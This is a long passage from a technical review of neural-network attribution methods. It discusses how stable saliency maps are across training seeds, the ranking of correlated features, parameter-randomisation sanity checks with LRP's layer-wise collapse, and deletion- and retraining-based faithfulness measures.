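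Whether this noise is a defect depends on what the map is for. A hospital that wants to know why its own network flagged a scan doesn't need maps from other networks, and differences between the maps may reflect real differences in what the networks learned. But for a researcher who wants to find out which features of a tissue sample predict tumour growth, a pattern that disappears when the network is retrained with a different seed is poor evidence. Woerl and colleagues have the researcher's purpose in mind and recommend averaging maps over many trained networks, which raises the ratio about 5.5-fold for 30 networks and 7-fold for 50. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and still depends on the architecture.

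Smoothing the maps of a single network takes much less computation. To test how much this helps, Ye trained two ResNet-50 networks on disjoint subsets of ImageNet, each with 500,000 images, and compared their maps for the same test images. The smoothed maps used 100 samples with noise at 15% of the pixel range. Ye compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map, measuring overlap as the number of shared pixels divided by the number that appeared in at least one of the two sets. For plain gradients, smoothing doubled the overlap from 0.061 to 0.122, which corresponds to an increase from about 57 to about 109 shared pixels out of 500.

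The overlap for Integrated Gradients also roughly doubled, from 0.085 to 0.163. For Grad-CAM it rose from 0.110 to 0.158, although the maps became slightly less alike on a measure of visual similarity. Smoothing also increased the overlap between networks with different architectures. For ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T, the overlap of the gradient maps rose from 0.025 to 0.068.

Stronger smoothing also moves maps further from the plain gradient, and Ye calls this a stability-fidelity trade-off. Fidelity here means closeness to the unsmoothed map, not faithfulness to the network. Ye suggests favoring fidelity when debugging a misclassification and stability when studying a phenomenon.

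Ye also reports that the Euclidean distance between the two networks' maps falls as the noise grows. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because averaging slopes of opposite sign shrinks the maps' values, and two maps of zeros would have a distance of zero. The overlap does not depend on the overall size of the values, so its increase is a real gain in agreement, but almost four-fifths of the top pixels still differ.

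### Rankings of correlated features

Many users care less about the exact scores than about which feature ranks first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about such rankings for collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated with each other. They consider a feature's overall importance φⱼ(f) in a model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and define three properties:

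- A ranking is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of attribution scores.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives j the higher score and another that gives k the higher score. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

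The proof is by contradiction. If a ranking were faithful, stable and complete, completeness would require it to place one of the two features, say j, above the other, k, and stability would require the same order for every model. But some model gives k the higher score, and a ranking faithful to that model must place k above j. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

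The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, and the argument for that assumption is symmetry. If two features play the same role in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, swapping them in a model gives an equally accurate model with their scores exchanged. Each feature is then equally likely to score higher, so two training runs disagree on their order half of the time.

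Correlation alone does not make two features change order between models. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on two correlated features and counted how often their order reversed between models. With equal effects, it reversed about half the time at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. At a correlation of 0.7, the reversals stopped once the effects differed by 0.2, for example 1.1 and 0.9. At 0.9, the paper's results conflict for the same difference of 0.2, with reversals in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and none in another. The theorem therefore concerns features that are nearly interchangeable, a narrower class than the paper's subtitle suggests.

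Such features still seem common. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68%. They consider this a lower bound because the survey had only 32% power at its 10% threshold. Elsewhere they cite a survey that flagged no unstable pairs in 40% of its 37 datasets.

### What an ensemble buys and costs

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains models with different seeds, averages their absolute SHAP values and reports ties between features it cannot separate. In simulated data, pairs of features within a correlated group changed order in 16–19% of comparisons between single models and in 3–4% of comparisons between ensembles of 25 models. The rate for ensembles is higher than the figure in the paper's summary, which is less than 1%.

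The number of models needed depends on the average gap Δ between two features' scores and on the standard deviation s of that gap between models. To keep the reversal rate below 5%, their formula requires

M ≥ 2.71 · s² / Δ²

For one pair in a breast cancer dataset, Δ/s is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. With 25 models, the pair still changed places about 30% of the time.

If two features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no ensemble is large enough to order them reliably. Their averages will usually differ slightly, and a second ensemble will reverse their order half of the time. An exact tie requires a balanced ensemble, in which each feature dominates equally often. Without one, the user needs a rule such as the paper's test, which treats two features as tied if their average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

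An ensemble requires extra training, and averaging its maps loses information about the model in use. For the two identical features, half of the models have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). The average, (½, ½), is stable but doesn't match the gradient of any model in the ensemble.

Caraker and colleagues apply the method to loan refusals, for which United States law requires lenders to state the main reasons. SHAP may rank income first with one seed and the debt-to-income ratio first with another. They recommend that the lender name both as joint factors. Naming both describes well what such models tend to use, but if the lender's actual model relied almost entirely on income, that model's own map would give the applicant a more accurate reason.

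### RoSHAP

An average also hides how much the scores vary. Xiang and colleagues propose to estimate the whole distribution of a feature's score and then summarise it in one number. They draw a random sample of the data with replacement, refit the model, and compute SHAP values for the examples that the sample left out. For each refit, the feature's score is the sum of its absolute SHAP values. After many refits they compute

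RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the score is zero, m is the median of the nonzero scores, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. The formula rewards features that the models use often, with large and steady scores.

In the simulation with ten informative features among 1,000, a single SHAP run placed four of them in the top 12. RoSHAP placed eight there, with either 10 or 1,000 refits. The extra refits mainly helped the weak features. The lowest-ranked informative feature came 317th with 10 refits and 85th with 1,000. To justify using few refits, Xiang and colleagues prove that the scores are approximately normally distributed as long as they aren't dominated by a few examples. This condition failed on the cancer data, so they estimated the distribution directly from 500 refits.

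They also refitted an image classifier 50 times. For one picture of a ship, the patch with the largest SHAP value was on the water in one refit and on the ship in another, although most of the models classified the picture correctly. In the combined map, most of the attribution was on the ship.

The formula can mislead when the standard deviation is small. A feature with a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 gets a RoSHAP of 10, while a feature with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets only 4. RoSHAP also penalises interchangeable features. Suppose two identical features each score 10 in half of the refits and 0 in the rest. Then P₀ = ½, m = 10 and s = 5, so each gets a RoSHAP of 10. A feature without a duplicate, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, gets 100, although it contributes no more to each model than the pair does. The full distribution would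 show the difference, since each duplicate's scores cluster at 0 and 10. RoSHAP is therefore more useful for choosing a short list of predictors than for judging how much each one matters.

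## Model sensitivity: whether a map depends on what the network learned

A map can be stable because it barely depends on the network, like the output of a program that only traces outlines. To rule this out, researchers change the learned parameters or the class being explained and check whether the map changes too.

### The randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down until no learned weights remained. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. In a second version they randomised each layer on its own and left the rest intact. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits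 and pictures of clothing.

Their similarity measures included the rank correlation between the two maps, computed with both signed scores and absolute values, and SSIM (structural similarity). SSIM compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, gave the same map at every stage. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept both maps unchanged for the early layers. Using their own code, they confirmed that Guided Backpropagation ignores the last layer.

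In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had random weights, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

A linear model shows how attribution maps can look similar even when the weights are unrelated. Suppose half the pixels of an image are black, with value 0, and the rest have value 1. Gradient times input then gives every black pixel a score of 0, whatever the weights. If we draw two unrelated sets of Gaussian weights, the absolute scores still have a rank correlation of 6/7, or about 0.86, because both maps rank the black pixels lowest. The signed scores have a correlation of 0. The weights determine only the signs and sizes of the scores outside the black region, whose shape comes from the image.

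Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the training labels instead of the weights, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person who saw only that map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

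### How later layers drop out of a map

Sixt and colleagues found that many more methods fail the test, including several forms of LRP. They also proved a theorem that explains much of the failure. The theorem applies to LRP-β with β = 0, whose layer matrices have no negative entries.

A small example network has two classes, two pixels and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The output layer's matrix, M₃, has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), so the two classes depend on quite different neurons. M₂ has the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and M₁ has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The table shows how the relevance of each class is passed back to the pixels.

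| Product | Class 1 | Class 2 | Difference in first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₃ | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.7 |
| M₃ · M₂ | (0.66, 0.34) | (0.38, 0.62) | 0.28 |
| M₃ · M₂ · M₁ | (0.498, 0.502) | (0.414, 0.586) | 0.084 |

Each multiplication replaces each row with a weighted average of the next matrix's rows, and because all the new rows average the same set, they resemble each other. M₂ multiplies the difference between rows by 0.4, and M₁ by 0.3. Ten more layers like M₁ would reduce it to 0.0000005.

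The rows of M₁, drawn as arrows from the origin, all point into the same quadrant because they have no negative entries. The layer above can only mix them with non-negative weights, so every mixture lies in the cone between the outermost arrows. The next layer mixes those mixtures, and the cone narrows again. In the example, the rows of M₂ · M₁ are (0.51, 0.49) and (0.39, 0.61), so the first pixel's score lies between 0.39 and 0.51 whether the output weights are learned or random.

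In the limit, the cone shrinks to a single direction. All rows of the product are then multiples of one row, so the product has rank one and the later layers can only rescale the map. If the explained class score is negative, the rescaling reverses the sign of every pixel's score. The theorem assumes that the layer matrices approach a limit in which no row is zero and every two rows share an input.

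For β = 0, one can also bound how fast the maps converge. If any two neurons in a layer send at least a fraction s of their relevance to the same inputs, that layer multiplies the total difference between two maps by at most 1 − s. Neurons in a fully connected layer usually share many inputs, but distant neurons in a convolutional layer share none, so convolutional layers make the maps alike within each neighbourhood first and more slowly across the whole image.

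This convergence happens within a single map of a single input, as relevance passes through more layers, and it removes information about the prediction. It is unrelated to the convergence of averaged maps over samples, which removes sampling error.

### Cats, dogs and DeepLIFT

Sixt and colleagues tested the consequences with 200 images on VGG-16 (a convolutional network with three fully connected layers at the top), ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In one test they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the methods that converge over layers. On VGG-16, for example, they reported a difference of 0.000371 between the Persian cat and King Charles spaniel maps after scaling both to run from 0 to 1. For the other methods, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8.

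They also started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified backward rule. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for β = 0 was above 0.999999, so the problem can occur without a very deep network.

The theorem doesn't cover β above 0, where the matrices have negative entries, but maps can still converge there. If every layer's matrix has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which LRP-β can produce with β = 1, the maps for the two classes after three layers are (14, −13) and (−13, 14). These are almost exact opposites, so each pixel has nearly the same absolute score in both. In the experiments, maps with β = 1 also converged. Those with β = 4 converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50.

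DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method to pass. It compares the input with a reference input and passes the differences back, keeping positive and negative relevance separate. In its rule for linear layers, however, negative weights turn some negative relevance into positive relevance and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods, which is good evidence that the mixing prevents convergence.

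Common fixes help only partly. One uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and LRP-β below them. On VGG-16, the maps then changed under randomisation, but the top layers could only brighten or darken whole regions, not bring out different details. The fix did not prevent the collapse on ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for VGG-16. It compared maps for the network's top two predicted classes on 50 photographs. Every relevance rule tested except the basic one ranked the pixels almost the same for both classes. The comparison used the absolute values of the scores, so it would miss a reversal of signs, but a user looking for the most important pixels would find nearly the same ones for either class.

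The pixel map may not show changes in higher layers. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the distributions of backward paths in their network game before and after randomisation, and found that they differed clearly even where the pixel maps looked alike. Similarly, in the small example, relevance for class 1 starts through the first neuron 90% of the time and relevance for class 2 only 20% of the time, but both end up spread over the pixels in similar proportions. So the backward computation depends on the weights, but someone who sees only the heatmap cannot tell.

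### What a bound without weights can and cannot tell

LRP-β with β = 0 also has the tightest sampling bound, with scores between 0 and 1 at any depth. The bound and the collapse both occur because each layer takes weighted averages. An average cannot leave the range of the numbers it combines, which keeps the scores bounded, and averages of the same numbers lie closer together than the numbers themselves, which causes the collapse.

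The collapse may also speed up sampling convergence. Noise on the input changes the fractions in every layer, but changes in the later layers barely affect the pixels' scores. If noise moved class 1's row in M₃ from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8), the first pixel's score would fall only from 0.498 to 0.414. The sampling error for β = 0 could therefore be small partly because the map depends so little on the later layers. The experiments on averaged LRP maps do not separate this effect from others.

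The bound also holds for random weights, so averages of 100 maps from a trained ResNet-50 and from an untrained copy have the same error limit. Each average is near its own expected map, but the bound doesn't determine whether the two expected maps differ. A method that gave each of d pixels the score 1/d would have no sampling error even with a single sample, although its maps wouldn't depend on the model.

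The bound on the gradient does not test model sensitivity, because it depends on the weights only through the norms of the weight matrices, and a random network can have the same norms as a trained one.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan write that their finding explains why LRP responds weakly when one randomises a network from the top. This explanation seems incomplete. Even if scores stay between 0 and 1, one network can put all the relevance on the first pixel and another can put it all on the last, so bounded scores do not imply similar maps. The bound does explain why the scores neither explode nor vanish under random weights of a different scale. But the comparisons that found LRP's weak response typically normalise the maps first, which removes differences in scale. The rank-one theorem is a better explanation because it concerns the pattern of the scores.

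### Noise scores best

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the model's parameters, but they object to ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change when those parameters are randomized.

Their first argument is that the test favors noisy maps. SSIM depends partly on the covariance between two patches and is close to its minimum when that covariance is zero. They prove that, for fixed patch averages and non-negative covariance, uncorrelated maps have the lowest expected score. A method that returned new random numbers for every network would therefore do best on the test. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good results may be partly undeserved.

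Suppose a map is the sum of an outline with variance 1, which does not depend on the weights, and noise with variance 9, which changes completely when the weights change. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The method looks very sensitive to the weights, although the outline, the only part of the map with visible structure, did not change.

### What randomisation leaves in place

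The second argument is that a faithful map should not change completely, because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers ignore a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map has to give it a score near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder, Weber and colleagues kept the layers of VGG-16 up to the twelfth and randomised the rest with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant.

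Strong activations also tend to stay influential. A neuron with random weights might have two equally large groups of inputs, one with activations at least ten times as large as the other's. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total contribution has at most a 3.2% chance of exceeding it. With a hundred times as many weak inputs as strong ones, that chance is at most 25%. This result covers one neuron, but the VGG-16 maps suggest something similar holds for whole networks.

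Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores after one late convolutional layer was randomised correlated strongly with the scores before. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. Since the network's output was nearly the same, a completely different map would have been wrong.

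This argument is convincing for a single layer in a network with skip connections. It is less convincing for the output layer, because randomizing the weights there removes the connection between a class score and its class. The original and randomized networks may still use the same parts of the image, but roughly half of the features that raised the score in the original would lower it in the randomized one. A faithful signed map should reflect this change, but a map with β = 0 cannot show which features count against a class. The argument also does not apply to the cat and dog maps, which come from one trained network with no random weights.

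### Signs and tasks

A method can fail the test just because the test discards signs. In a response to the 2018 paper, cited by Binder, Weber and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly found that Integrated Gradients passes when the test keeps the signs. This agrees with the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported, and with the linear example above. The objection does not apply to LRP with β = 0, because its scores all have the same sign.

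The task also affects what a comparison of trained and untrained networks can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit. Both networks may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps may be weak evidence about the attribution method.

They built tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a shape next to the digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. In the examples they show, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps both highlighted the relevant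 object for the trained network and differed from the untrained network's maps.

Guided Backpropagation is therefore sensitive to the model in at least some cases. But the networks compared could differ in every layer, and Sixt and colleagues give evidence that such methods ignore the later layers. A map that depends only on the early layers would pass the test whenever training changes what those layers respond to. Yona and Greenfeld instead conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods once the task is suitable. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the test necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator and returned its output as scores would pass without explaining anything.

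### Repaired tests and averaged maps

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom up. With 50 copies, the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which means that the maps before and after randomisation looked more alike. The scores of LRP with β = 0 and Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. Using more copies made little further difference.

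This can happen if the expected maps of the trained and the random network share an outline, because averaging reduces the noise until the outline dominates both. In the outline-and-noise example, averaging 50 maps with independent noise reduces the noise variance from 9 to 0.18 and raises the correlation from 0.1 to 1/1.18 = 0.85.

However, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounted for only part of the gradient methods' advantage.

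The other repair, Efficient MPRT, compares histograms of the maps' scores instead of comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It computes the entropy of each histogram and measures how much the entropy rises when the whole network is randomized. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods by this measure. But a histogram doesn't include positions, so a map would appear unchanged even if all its scores moved to different pixels.

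No method was best on every task. All of them changed to some degree under randomisation, which is enough to pass a yes-or-no test, but Hedström and colleagues judged their scores poor in absolute terms. They also checked whether each test's results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average over their 16 settings was about 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. The two variants improve only slightly on the original, and a ranking of methods from any of the three tests deserves caution.

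An averaged map can still fail in practice. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 images of apple leaves. After the final classifier was randomised, SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Randomising the last feature block as well gave 0.81 and 0.37, and randomising the next blocks too lowered the SmoothGrad correlation to 0.32. The study attributes much of the map to low-level image structure. That seems too strong, since such structure would survive in any network with the same input, and the correlation for a fully random network was only 0.26. The results fit better with a map that depends on the learned features but very little on how the classifier uses them.

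Whether a map appears sensitive to what the network learned can depend on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a transformer that produces a map as part of its own computation. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the original and new maps was still 0.963, which suggests an insensitive map. But the overlap between their highest-scoring tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Maps without negative scores have a high cosine similarity whenever the scores vary little around their average. If two unrelated maps each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + s²), so a standard deviation of 0.2 is enough to give 0.96.

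The same formula is a reason not to rely too heavily on the cosine threshold of 0.99 in the tests of convergence over layers. The SSIM results from those tests are stronger evidence, because SSIM also compares how scores vary around their local averages. By January 2026 some researchers had adopted the more modest use of the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and reported an SSIM of about 0.45 to 0.56 for its own variant of LRP, but treated this only as a supplementary check.

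### Why occlusion favours the methods that fail

The 2023 critique by Binder, Weber and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of test, because the methods that did worst under randomisation did best under occlusion. For the occlusion test, they covered the highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches, one after another, and recorded how fast the probability of the class fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants found influential regions considerably better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did. In the 2022 version of the paper, they used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three convolutional networks, and covered up to 30 regions per image.

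Both results can be right because they concern different properties of a map. Suppose a photograph shows one dog on grass, and the scores for many classes depend on the dog's pixels and hardly on the grass. A map that marks the dog will do well under occlusion, even if it is identical for every class. As Sixt and colleagues note, ImageNet pictures contain only one class of object, so they rarely expose class insensitivity. The 2026 comparison on VGG-16 supports this reading. Maps that covered the animal scored well in its removal tests, and nearly all of the rules it compared ranked the pixels almost the same way for the second class as for the first.

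The occlusion results are therefore good evidence that these maps find regions the network uses, and that they do so better than a noisy gradient map. They don't refute the finding that the maps ignore much of the computation in the later layers. That omission may not matter for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features predict the disease and no competing object appears in the image. But the omission matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why VGG-16 chose one dog breed over another, because the β = 0 map for the rejected breed would look almost the same.

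## Faithfulness: whether high-scoring features drive the output

The occlusion test is one of several ways to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a model's output depends on the features that a map scores highly. All of them change the input and record the effect on the output, but they can rank the same maps differently.

### Measures that prefer different maps

To produce a deletion curve, the tester removes features from the complete input, highest score first, and records the output after each step. Removal usually means painting pixels a fixed colour. A faithful map should make the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and adds features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both curves use only the order of the scores.

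Other measures also use the size of the scores. The simplest removes each feature on its own and correlates the drop in output with that feature's score. Some versions instead remove random sets of features and compare the drop with the sum of the scores in each set.

Infidelity, the measure that *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* introduced, treats the map φ as a prediction. If I is a random change subtracted from the input, the map predicts that the output will fall by I·φ, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

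E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of change to the input. Researchers must therefore decide which changes matter before they can use infidelity to choose between methods.

Redundancy can make a correct map look wrong. For example, f(x) = 10·max(x₁, x₂) + 3x₃ + 2x₄ equals 15 at the input (1, 0.9, 1, 1). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (10, 0, 3, 2), which is correct because the maximum comes from x₁, not x₂. But if we delete x₁ by setting it to zero, the maximum becomes x₂, so the output falls by only 1 instead of 10. Deleting the features from highest to lowest score gives the curve 15, 14, 11, 9, 0.

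Another map, with the scores (1, 0, 3, 2), accounts for only 6 of the 15 points and ranks x₁ third. Its deletion curve is 15, 12, 10, 9, 0, which is never higher than the previous map's and mostly lower, so it is the better map by this measure.

The table adds the Shapley values and two other measures. The areas are the average output over the four steps.

| Map | Scores | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with single removals |
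|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (10, 0, 3, 2) | 8.5 | 13.25 | 0.03 |
| Shapley values | (5.5, 4.5, 3, 2) | 5.25 | 12 | −0.66 |
| Single removals | (1, 0, 3, 2) | 7.75 | 9.5 | 1 |

A different method scores best on each measure. The Shapley values do best on deletion because they rank both redundant features first, and worst on correlation because removing either feature alone changes the output little.

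No order is best at every step of the deletion curve either, because the best single feature to delete is x₃ but the best pair is x₁ and x₂. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that the ranking with the largest insertion area contains the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller best set. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models.

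### Inputs the network has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that they feed the network inputs unlike its training data. A photograph with a third of its pixels painted black looks unlike the images in ImageNet. If the class probability falls, the cause may be the missing features or the black pixels themselves.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on the result and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, its accuracy does not fall merely because gaps are unfamiliar. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better on this test than a random ranking of pixels, and sometimes did worse.

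But the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. In the example above, a network retrained without x₁ could learn to use x₂ and might lose little accuracy, although x₁ supplies two-thirds of the original output. ROAR measures how much information about the class is lost when those pixels are deleted. It also can't score a single map, only a method over a whole dataset.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can give the new network an additional cue. If a method always deletes the outline of a bird, the network can use the shape of the hole to identify the bird.

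Redundancy between neighbouring pixels is a further problem. When a map's high-scoring pixels are scattered, removing them leaves neighbours that contain almost the same information. In a ROAR test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found no drop in accuracy for Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks) or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps eliminated the difference.

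*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested this effect directly by blurring finished maps. Blurring doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about what the network does. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons on three image datasets, and taking the largest score in each neighbourhood improved it in 74. This is strong evidence that ROAR rewards smoothness itself, which matters for averaged maps because they tend to look smoother than single ones.

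Another reply is to choose better replacements for the deleted pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the shape of the deleted region hard to detect, so retraining matters less. The paper's rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring were.

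ROAD thus needs much less computation than ROAR, but it still gives better results to smooth maps. Blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of the same 81 comparisons. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this restricts it to images.

A generative model can replace removed features more realistically, but the replacements depend on the features that remain. If x₂ nearly determines x₁ in the data, a good generator will restore x₁, and the network's output won't change. The test then measures how informative a feature is, as do the conditional Shapley values that Sarpong and Commey describe. The generator's errors also affect the result.

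So each repair makes the inputs more familiar to the network but also changes what the test measures. A plain filling that barely disturbs the network seems better than retraining for learning what a particular network does with a particular image, provided that the result holds for several such fillings.

### How far the measures agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked the measures against each other on one small convolutional network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. For each image, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

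Changing only the filling, the colour that replaces removed pixels, changed which method did best. When the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the average colour and SHAP did best with random colours. Across images, the scores under the two fillings had rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the attribution method.

Different measures agreed much less. The correlation measure, which removes one pixel at a time, had a rank correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34 with the deletion score. Deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first reversed the ranking of methods obtained by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first. The two orders should be equally good tests, since deleting the pixels that a faithful map scores lowest would leave the output unchanged. The edge detector was among the best methods when the lowest-scoring pixels went first. It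 gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over those removes little information, whatever the network has learned.

Rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's α is 1 if every image ranks the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are random. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues caution that the results come from one network and may not hold elsewhere.

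A study of breast scans shows how a bad filling can hide real differences. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to classify MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing, and the model reached 57% accuracy on these. They removed image patches in steps of 5% and compared several fillings against attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for four of the rankings, where lower is better.

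| Ranking of patches | Black | Image's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The black and white values were far outside the range of real scans. With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of a random ranking, probably because the patches disrupted the model's output wherever they were placed. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better than random with attention masking.

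In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, took the first two places under all four kinds of removal, and the differences between them were well within the confidence intervals. The filling mainly affected whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. These results support a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that method rankings depend strongly on the filling.

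They also found that much of a map's score can come from class information. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, the deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random ranking. The difference in score between a class-specific map and a map that is the same for every class is therefore partly due to only the first using class information.

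### Heart videos and relevance maps for transformers

Medical researchers often judge a map by its overlap with an expert's drawing. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) asked whether this overlap shows what a model uses. They studied two models that estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from ultrasound videos. They used Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network, R(2+1)D, and Chefer relevance maps for a transformer, VideoMAE. Chefer relevance multiplies attention weights by gradients and passes the results back through the layers.

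The maps overlapped with the traced ventricle 4.20 times as much as random maps did for the convolutional network, and 3.55 times as much for the transformer. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, and did the same to a control region of equal size. Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's estimate 6.0 times as much as replacing the control region did, but it changed the transformer's estimate only 2.0 times as much.

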